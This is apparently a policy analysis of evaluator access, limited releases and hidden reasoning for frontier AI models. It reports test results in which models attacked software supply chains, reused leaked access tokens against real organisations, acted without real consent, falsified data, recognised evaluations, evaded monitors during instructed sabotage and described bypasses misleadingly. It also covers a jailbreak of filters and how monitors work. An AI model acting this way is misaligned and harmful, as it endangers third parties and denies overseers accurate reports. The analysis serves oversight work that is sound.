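To make requests easier to discuss, Charnock and colleagues combine the items into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, raw chain of thought, version without refusals, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, filter responses | All activations and gradients (how a change in each weight would change the error), custom training objectives, direct access to filters |
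| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, detailed evaluation methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, harness design, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

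AL1 is more demanding than its description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less time than it requires. AL2 is meant to reflect the best current practice, but Charnock and colleagues assemble it from separate precedents, such as the log-probabilities and fine-tuning that OpenAI offered in 2023. These precedents show that each item is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had all of them for one model. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can clearly provide AL2, which seems right because the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

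The Code asks for "appropriate" access without listing what that includes. It recognises best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods as possible standards. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation, and they caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply. A developer could also dispute individual items. For instance, Charnock and colleagues infer that AL1 must include versions with few safeguards because the Code requires such versions for monitoring after release, and they see no reason why providing these versions earlier would cost more.

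The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. During development, they may use lighter evaluations that need not meet the standards in Appendix 3, which contains the rules on evaluators' access and time. An evaluator who wants access to a model while only the developer's staff are using it will therefore probably need a separate agreement.

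According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can also avoid the duty to use independent evaluators by showing either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions have sensible uses, but the first could still let an untested model through if the similarity rests on benchmarks that miss the relevant difference.

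Evaluators can't tell from access to a model whether the company follows its own safety rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, including internal use, security and how managers make decisions. They place the best current practice at the first level and want leading developers to reach the second soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit a company at the top two levels. An evaluator with AL3 access to a model might therefore still have to trust much of what the company says.

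### One version, in one configuration

Twenty business days is long enough for the developer to change the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the version an evaluator receives at the start may differ too much from the one customers get. Evaluators often have to work with early versions. AISI, for instance, tested what it called a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the result applies to the new version only to the extent that someone can argue the change made no difference.

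A quick retest gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the evaluator saw no failures in 1,000 trials of the early version, then had time for only 100 trials of the final one, also without failures. Taken alone, the retest puts the upper bound on the released model's failure rate at about 3%, ten times the bound for the early version. A sensible agreement would let evaluators build their tests on an early checkpoint, reserve enough days to run them in full on the version intended for release, and require the developer to report later changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. This works only if readers can tell which version they are using.

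The configuration that evaluators test matters as much as the model version. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack a software supply chain without permission by tampering with code that other people's programs depend on. In simulations, AISI found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

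OpenAI had meanwhile found Astra better behaved than Sol. It ran both models through a simulation of its staff's coding tasks and counted the more serious flags for misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports 34 such flags for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks, or about 0.06% and 0.13%. But flags for seeking out credentials were more common for Astra.

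Both results can be correct. The tasks were different, and a model that usually stays within limits may still overstep them given a particular opportunity. Some of the fall in flags could also be a fall in detection, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Neither result shows how often Astra will overstep in a customer's use. OpenAI released Astra with filters and with monitoring of every session in which the model uses tools, and a customer's own harness might change the rate further. To inform a customer's decision, the evaluator would need to repeat the test with the safeguards and tools the customer will have. Testing the version without filters is still the better way to learn what happens if those safeguards fail.

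Comparisons between published scores need the same care. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it originally reported on. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected Astra's results on a health test, which it had run with the wrong settings.

### When more access helps

If a developer will grant only some of what an evaluator wants, it would help to know which items make the most difference. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in three kinds of audit. They varied the probe's size, how many queries it got and how much of the target model it could see, and ran each combination to see when extra queries made up for missing access.

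In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an evaluator can see without access to the internals.

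The second audit tested whether the probe could detect a developer cheating by answering a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only the final prediction, the probe stayed at 0.5 however many queries it had, so asking more questions doesn't help an evaluator who suspects this kind of cheating but sees only final predictions. The model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.

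The third audit, lie detection, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score reached 0.98. These results suggest that a developer that refuses full white-box access could compromise by sharing only that layer, which reveals much less than the weights do.

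The probes' good scores did not carry over to new kinds of lie. The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and with full access and the most data they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on others. They did worst when a model facing a user with harmful intentions chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. In that case, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and log-probabilities worked better than hidden layers. This closely resembles a model quietly underperforming, which worries people who test for dangerous capabilities. It would be unwise to assume that activations can already make up for a less informative chain of thought.

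The study has other limits. Two of its three audits used tiny classifiers, and a better method might get more out of the same access. None of the audits tried to elicit a dangerous capability, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning or versions without refusals. Its advice to set access, data and computing together, based on the audit's purpose, still seems sound. For example, an agreement that promises log-probabilities but allows only 50 queries would be of little use for most purposes.

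### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers never negotiate an agreement of this kind. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that a company's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and academic researchers and civil society have black-box access to the released system. But Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators, too, are often limited to black-box access.

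A researcher who waits for the release tests the commercial service, with its filters and rate limits. The results come too late to influence the decision to release the model, and the researcher can mistake a good filter for a harmless model. But the researcher chooses the questions and does not depend on an invitation that the company might withdraw. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent auditors with little access. Oversight needs both, because it is difficult to write a contract that covers questions nobody inside thought of.

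Developers could help researchers more without opening the model any further. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises to protect researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice. If developers offered log-probabilities and kept old versions available, other laboratories could repeat a published test, which they otherwise can't do once the developer has replaced the model.

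### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers' first objection is that access leaks secrets. For example, log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next piece of text, can expose part of its design. The model computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so someone who collects enough scores can work out how long that list is. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some circumstances could help an attacker reconstruct the model's weights. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real attack.

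Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an API or visit the office. Accounts can expire automatically and give each person access only to the files they need, and logs can record who did what. These measures are good protection against theft by outsiders, but the logs also show the developer what the evaluator is testing, and a developer could train its next model to pass those tests. Confidentiality agreements protect secrets but may also keep unwelcome findings from the public.

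The more technical remedies are not ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer where each side can hide its data from the other, still require every party to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model, but Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

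Staff time is a more ordinary problem. Somebody has to set up the accounts, answer questions and review what information leaves the company, and the people who know how are busy with the release. A named liaison helps, as do standard terms that save both sides from negotiating each time, but neither removes the conflict with the release date. A developer that wants to launch next week can't give evaluators 20 business days without delaying the launch, and that delay is probably a larger obstacle than the liaison's salary.

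Outside testing can also harm uninvolved people. In 2026 AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them over 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents live internet access to match what a human attacker has. Some agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another laboratory's models, and that the instructions had named the networks in scope. CyberScoop reports that Sol tried to recover accounts using access tokens that another agent had left behind.

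OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, and on 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Developers now have a better argument for refusing access than the risk to their trade secrets. But a request about the filters is separate from a request for an internet connection, and an evaluator can often do without the connection. AISI's Astra test used simulated software maintainers, who could not be harmed, though a model may recognise a simulation more easily than the real internet.

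## Opening a model to selected customers first

In a limited release, the developer gives a small group of customers access to the model and uses what it observes to decide whether to let in more. Evaluators look for dangerous behaviour mostly on tasks they designed themselves, while customers bring their own files, tools and deadlines and run into problems that no evaluator thought to look for.

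### Four ways to hold a model back

A developer can offer a weaker model first, as OpenAI did with the smaller versions of GPT-2. It can also let in fewer users, leave out features, or set stricter safeguards than it hopes to need in the long run.

| Restriction | Example from 2026 | What the developer can learn | Reason to widen access | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model first | The public had Claude Opus 4.8 while selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview | How people use and misuse a model of this general kind | Misuse is manageable, and the stronger model adds no new danger | People misuse an ability that the stronger model has more of |
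| Fewer users | About 20 customers got GPT-5.6 first | Whether the system copes with real work | Serious faults have become rare | A serious new fault, or a customer who breaks the terms |
| Fewer features | A few testers got GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities | How specialists use the feature | The developer can identify and supervise legitimate users | A stolen account, or an attack nobody authorised |
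| Stricter safeguards | Claude Fable 5 handed risky requests to a weaker model | How often the filters block harmless work | Narrower filters stop the same attacks | A way round the filters that unlocks serious harm |

The last two columns describe what a careful developer would want to see. Anthropic gave no measurable threshold for the next step when it expanded access to Mythos Preview, and neither did OpenAI when it began previewing GPT-5.6. Outsiders therefore could not judge later whether either company had kept to its plan.

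The developer learns little from a weaker model about abilities that only the stronger one has. It can also withhold features such as fine-tuning or its own harness, but customers with API access can write a harness themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, to partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

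The public couldn't use the model, but Anthropic published its test methods, its results and an account of how the model finds and patches flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model card ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling. Readers still couldn't check the results themselves, because only the partners and any evaluators Anthropic had invited could rerun the tests.

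Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, because publishing the flaws before they are fixed would help attackers. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

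In the same post, Anthropic wrote that opening Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Neither post defines "robust enough", so readers can't tell whether Anthropic finished the safeguards that week or had a higher standard in mind in the first post.

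### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic put the same model on sale under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public, and filters checked its traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters off.

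Anthropic set Fable's filters so broadly that they blocked many harmless requests, and planned to narrow them later. Before launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

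Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its filters. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and all eight could. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also saw no risk beyond what other public models already posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. This is fairly good evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but the government's side of the argument never became public in comparable detail.

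The order also covered Mythos 5, though its users already worked without the cyber filters, so a way around Fable's filters revealed nothing new about their access. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, but Glasswing partners abroad still had to wait. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says this filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding more often.

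After this, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A scale like this would help a developer decide when to return to an earlier release stage, but the draft does not yet do so, because Anthropic promises rapid countermeasures for the worst cases without naming a score at which it would withdraw a model.

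### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI was also negotiating with the government that month. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first, at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the partners, who numbered about 20. They used the model through the API and Codex, so the preview did not include ChatGPT or its very different users.

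Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while the Associated Press and Bloomberg (via NDTV Profit) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the government picking the customers". His complaint fits the press version better.

OpenAI published a system card and selected test results with the preview, and promised a fuller set for the general release. It reported, for example, that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The public couldn't test that claim during the preview. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026).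 Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) dates general availability to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Anyone could then try Sol, but only with its safeguards on.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and had never given it to a model before. The company planned to release Astra soon but keep its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, would come next.

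OpenAI presented this limit as part of its safety preparations. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). People outside the testing group must rely on OpenAI, and on evaluators such as AISI and Irregular, to learn what Astra can do with its cyber filters off.

By November 2026, Anthropic was relying less on partners it had picked and more on customers who applied. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of the cheaper models. The public gets the same underlying model with the filters on, under the name Fable 5.2.

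The restricted version of these models runs alongside the public one, and Anthropic has announced no date for merging them, so limited release no longer looks like a stage before public release. Vetted customers therefore learn mostly about a system that the public may never use.

### What a quiet pilot can and can't show

Suppose that one account in 10,000 would misuse a model, and that the developer draws 20 accounts at random for a pilot. The chance that the pilot includes at least one misuser is

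1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. The pilot would almost certainly be quiet. Then, if the developer opened a million accounts after launch, about 100 of them would belong to misusers. For an even chance of including one misuser, the pilot would need about 6,900 accounts.

The pilot also does little to rule out higher rates. If none of 20 random accounts misuses the model, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misusers is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If a developer initially thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, a pilot with no misuse raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 50.5%, which is too small a change to base a decision on.

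These figures make the pilot look better than it is, because they assume that the developer notices all misuse. If it notices only half, the 0.2% falls to 0.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose organisations they had reason to trust, so seeing little misuse in a pilot is partly a sign that the vetting worked, and very little evidence of how strangers with stolen credit cards would behave. A large company may share its account with thousands of employees, which brings back some of the risk, but they could lose their jobs for misuse and their employer may be monitoring them.

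A pilot is much better at finding ordinary faults. If each of 20 customers runs 1,000 sessions, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 will appear about 20 times, and one that affects one session in 10,000 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once. These estimates assume that sessions are independent, but sessions at the same company tend to be similar. Twenty banks could also run a million sessions without encountering a fault that a hospital would find on its first day.

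OpenAI wanted its preview to show whether legitimate users could still do normal work quickly and reliably. Its filters could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and some harmless requests would be slow or fail. A pilot can measure how often filters interrupt sessions. If they interrupt 2% of 20,000 independent sessions, the standard error is only 0.1 percentage points. But someone must still work out which interruptions were mistakes. Anthropic's figure of under 5% for Fable, for example, includes requests the filters were right to stop.

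Pilots also show how customers use a model. Anthropic learned from the Glasswing partners that they could now find flaws with the model faster than people could verify, report and fix them, so Anthropic shifted more of its help towards patching. An evaluator counting flaws in a laboratory would probably have missed this bottleneck.

### Refusals are a poor guide to capability

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks because Anthropic had set the filters to block answers outright. Mythos 5 was the same model, and Anthropic considered it the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. The Fable 5 result was good evidence that the filters worked, at least against people who weren't trying to evade them, but it didn't measure what the model could do.

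The results become harder to read when a weaker model answers the blocked requests. Let c be the main model's success rate on a set of tasks, w the weaker model's rate and b the share of tasks that the filters divert. If the filters divert easy and hard tasks equally often, the tester sees a success rate of

(1 − b)c + bw.

With b = 0.9, w = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the score is 0.35. If the main model were only half as capable, with c = 0.4, the score would be 0.31. A tester could easily miss that difference in a small test. If the filters divert everything, the score no longer depends on c, and the tester has measured only the weaker model.

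Fable's users can see when a request is switched to another model, so a tester can exclude those answers. But the remaining tasks are those the filters judged harmless, which are a poor sample of what an attacker would try. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while API customers have to set up the switch themselves. The same test of Fable may therefore give different results through different interfaces.

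A model can refuse more prohibited requests than another and still be more capable. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in OpenAI's jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability a full level higher than Sol's, but judged by refusal rates alone, Astra might look like the less dangerous model to steal.

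Developers can repair part of this loss by publishing scores from both versions. Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research, so the safeguards barely lower the score there. On one cybersecurity test, it reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2. Its table lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on the same test, but each company's score comes from different tasks, so the 15-point gap is a poor measure of which model is better. The public also can't rerun the test on Mythos 5.2.

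### Who should choose the customers

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the agencies would set through a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency would decide whether each model qualified. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

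The 30 days come before the limited release, so government testers would see a model before the first outside customers did. The Associated Press, however, described the 30 days as coming before the public release. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview 24 days after the order, when the agencies had not finished the framework. Quartz describes the resulting customer list as going beyond the framework.

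Lawyers who advise companies on the order found gaps in the selection process. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers will have little scope to challenge a designation because the record is secret and the standard undefined. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) expects that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.

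OpenAI objected that a process like the one for GPT-5.6 keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. Altman's own objection was narrower. He says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he dislikes the government choosing customers. Anthropic supports a stronger government role and thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It says the June directive met none of those conditions.

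Altman is right to separate the two powers. A government may know about attackers and weak points in infrastructure that a company can't see. That is a good reason to let it test models early and to listen when it objects to a particular customer, but a much weaker reason to let officials choose every customer. Early access is worth money, and an official can use it to reward friends. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, after the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk, so even a well-founded government decision about its customers would have looked like retaliation.

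Developers know their models and can act quickly, but they also favour some companies over others. Amazon, for example, was a Glasswing launch partner and is Anthropic's main cloud backer. It clearly belongs on a list of critical software companies, and its tie to Anthropic did not stop its researchers from later reporting a weakness in Fable. But a smaller firm that Anthropic turned away would still find it hard to know why.

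Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, proposed giving release decisions to a review board. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, make a related proposal. They argue that developers can set their own access tiers quickly but without verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. They propose that independent evaluation bodies certify each system's tier, using published criteria and evidence requirements. If someone showed that a system's safeguards could be removed, the system would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move provisionally to a stricter tier until the developer supplied better evidence.

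Applying that rule to Fable in June might have led to a temporary restriction, with stated reasons and a way to get it lifted. The body might also have overreacted to a minor bypass, unless it used a severity scale like the one Anthropic is drafting. It would need access to the versions without filters, technical staff who can test them in days, and funding that neither the companies nor a hostile official can cut off. Setting this up will take years. In the meantime, whoever picks the customers could publish the selection criteria, the number of applicants and the number accepted, none of which would help an attacker.

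## What the interface returns: hidden and summarized reasoning

Once a model is on general sale, most of the people watching it are customers, who see less of its reasoning than the developer's staff or an evaluator with good access did. The commercial API returns the answer and may also return a summary of the reasoning, an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer can store but not read, or both.

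### One request, step by step

When the programmer asks the coding assistant to fix the failing login test, the assistant passes the request to the developer's API. The model writes its raw chain of thought on the developer's servers, using from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the customer has turned summaries on, a second process condenses this text as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the company uses a different model for this, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. The API then returns an answer or a request to use a tool.

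The model needs its earlier reasoning when the harness returns the test result. The developer can store the reasoning between requests, but some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. The API can instead send the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer's software returns it unchanged with the next request, and the developer's server decrypts it for the model to use.

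| Item | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The developer, and evaluators whose agreement includes it |
| Summary | A customer who turns summaries on, and the customer's users if the product shows it |
| Encrypted block | Only the developer, although the customer may hold the copy |
| Number of reasoning tokens | The customer, on the bill |
| Answer | The customer and its users |

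Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, a login test fails after an hour. The model tells the programmer that the code never refreshes an expired token, and says it is about to edit the file. The model writes these updates for the person watching, and the customer receives a summary of each one. They are useful for following the work, but an overseer shouldn't mistake them for the reasoning behind it.

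Customers can't easily get around the summary by asking the model to write out its thinking in the answer. Anthropic's newer models may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his machine and finding only a 600-character encrypted block where he expected the model's reasoning.

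### How the companies converged

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary, but developers using the API saw neither the reasoning nor a summary, even though they paid for every reasoning token, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. Other companies were more open at first. DeepSeek showed everyone the full reasoning of its R1 model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, which Anthropic advertised as "transparency into its step-by-step thought process". Google let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning in its online workbench, AI Studio.

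Anthropic and Google then restricted access to their models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the full text. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows that in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview stopped returning even the summary unless the customer asked for it. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw text with a summary in 2025. OpenAI has given slightly more access since o1 by letting API customers request summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* and the other two companies' guides now describe very similar arrangements.

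| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | November 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| Raw chain of thought | Never returned | No setting returns it | Not returned |
| Summary | On request; the newest models may require the organisation to verify its identity | On request for newer models; on by default up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | On request |
| Encrypted copy | Sent by default when OpenAI does not store the response | Sent with each block of reasoning | Sent with each block of reasoning |
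| Charge | Full reasoning | Full reasoning | Full reasoning |
| Earlier practice | No summary through the API for o1 | Full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw text in AI Studio for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Google's page covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What customers and auditors lose

Without the reasoning, it's hard to tell a sound answer from a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% right, and one correct answer in seven will be a guess. The raw reasoning would often show which ones. Someone who sees only the answers would need to ask each question several times, in different words, to find where the model was guessing.

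Errors also become harder to trace. If an assistant reports the wrong total for a stack of invoices, it may have misread one or added them up incorrectly, and each fault needs a different fix. VentureBeat reports that developers on Google's forum called its switch to summaries a "massive regression". One complained of having to guess why the model had failed, and another said the raw text had helped enormously in tuning agents.

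Some of the most useful passages in a model's reasoning state what it believes or intends. In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra often asked the simulated user for permission, and in 27% of cases went ahead after receiving only automated messages. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, in some of these cases Astra had recognised in its raw reasoning that the message was automated. Someone who saw only the actions might think it had mistaken an automatic reply for consent.

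Access to the reasoning also affected how Apollo Research interpreted its tests of Astra. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high-effort setting and 51% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who saw only the actions would probably consider that a huge improvement.

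Investigators depend on the same text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, led its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

Customers may also be holding personal data they can't see. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, showed that an encrypted block could contain a social security number the model had reasoned about. Green set up this case himself, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But if a hospital stores these blocks in its logs and a patient asks what data it has about them, the hospital can't search the blocks. Green also inferred that OpenAI and Anthropic each encrypted all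 customers' reasoning under a single key. Both companies' guides now describe restrictions on using a block outside the account that produced it, which limit misuse but don't let the customer read the block.

### Measurements of what the reasoning adds

OpenAI has published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that measure how much a reader gains from seeing a model's reasoning. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint in the request and asks the monitor whether the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to say how the model solved a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI runs each test with a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. It then checks the monitors' answers against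 the truth.

The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

When OpenAI ran these evaluations on Astra and Sol, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only the actions. It also generally did better when the reasoning was longer. The monitor was Sol itself, so the results don't show how well people would do with the same text.

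A customer who has left summaries off sees roughly what the actions-only monitor saw. None of the three conditions gave the monitor a commercial summary, so the results don't show which condition a customer with summaries would most resemble. A summary may keep nearly all of the important reasoning or almost none of it.

The difference matters when a customer reads a clean summary. Let p be the chance that the raw reasoning states an intention to cut a corner, and s the chance that the summary keeps such a statement. If the summary never invents one, the chance that a session with a clean summary still has such an intention in its reasoning is

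p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

With p = 1%, a clean summary reduces the chance to about 0.5% if s = 0.5 and to about 0.1% if s = 0.9. If the developer doesn't publish s, the customer can't tell how much reassurance to take from the summary. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no figure with that claim.

A model's actions are sometimes better evidence than its reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told models to do a genuine coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by switching off monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors given only the model's reasoning. Monitors given the actions did far better, and one that had the full record and tolerated false alarms missed almost nothing. A customer with a good action trace could therefore catch a lot of open sabotage without reading the reasoning. The trace helps much less when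 a model deliberately does poor work, because that can look exactly like an honest mistake.

### The raw text can leave out the real reason

Even someone with the full reasoning may not learn why a model answered as it did. In one set of health questions, OpenAI made a small change to the request that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained a plausible justification that didn't mention the change. In some coding tasks, Astra got around a restriction and described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't take the vague wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

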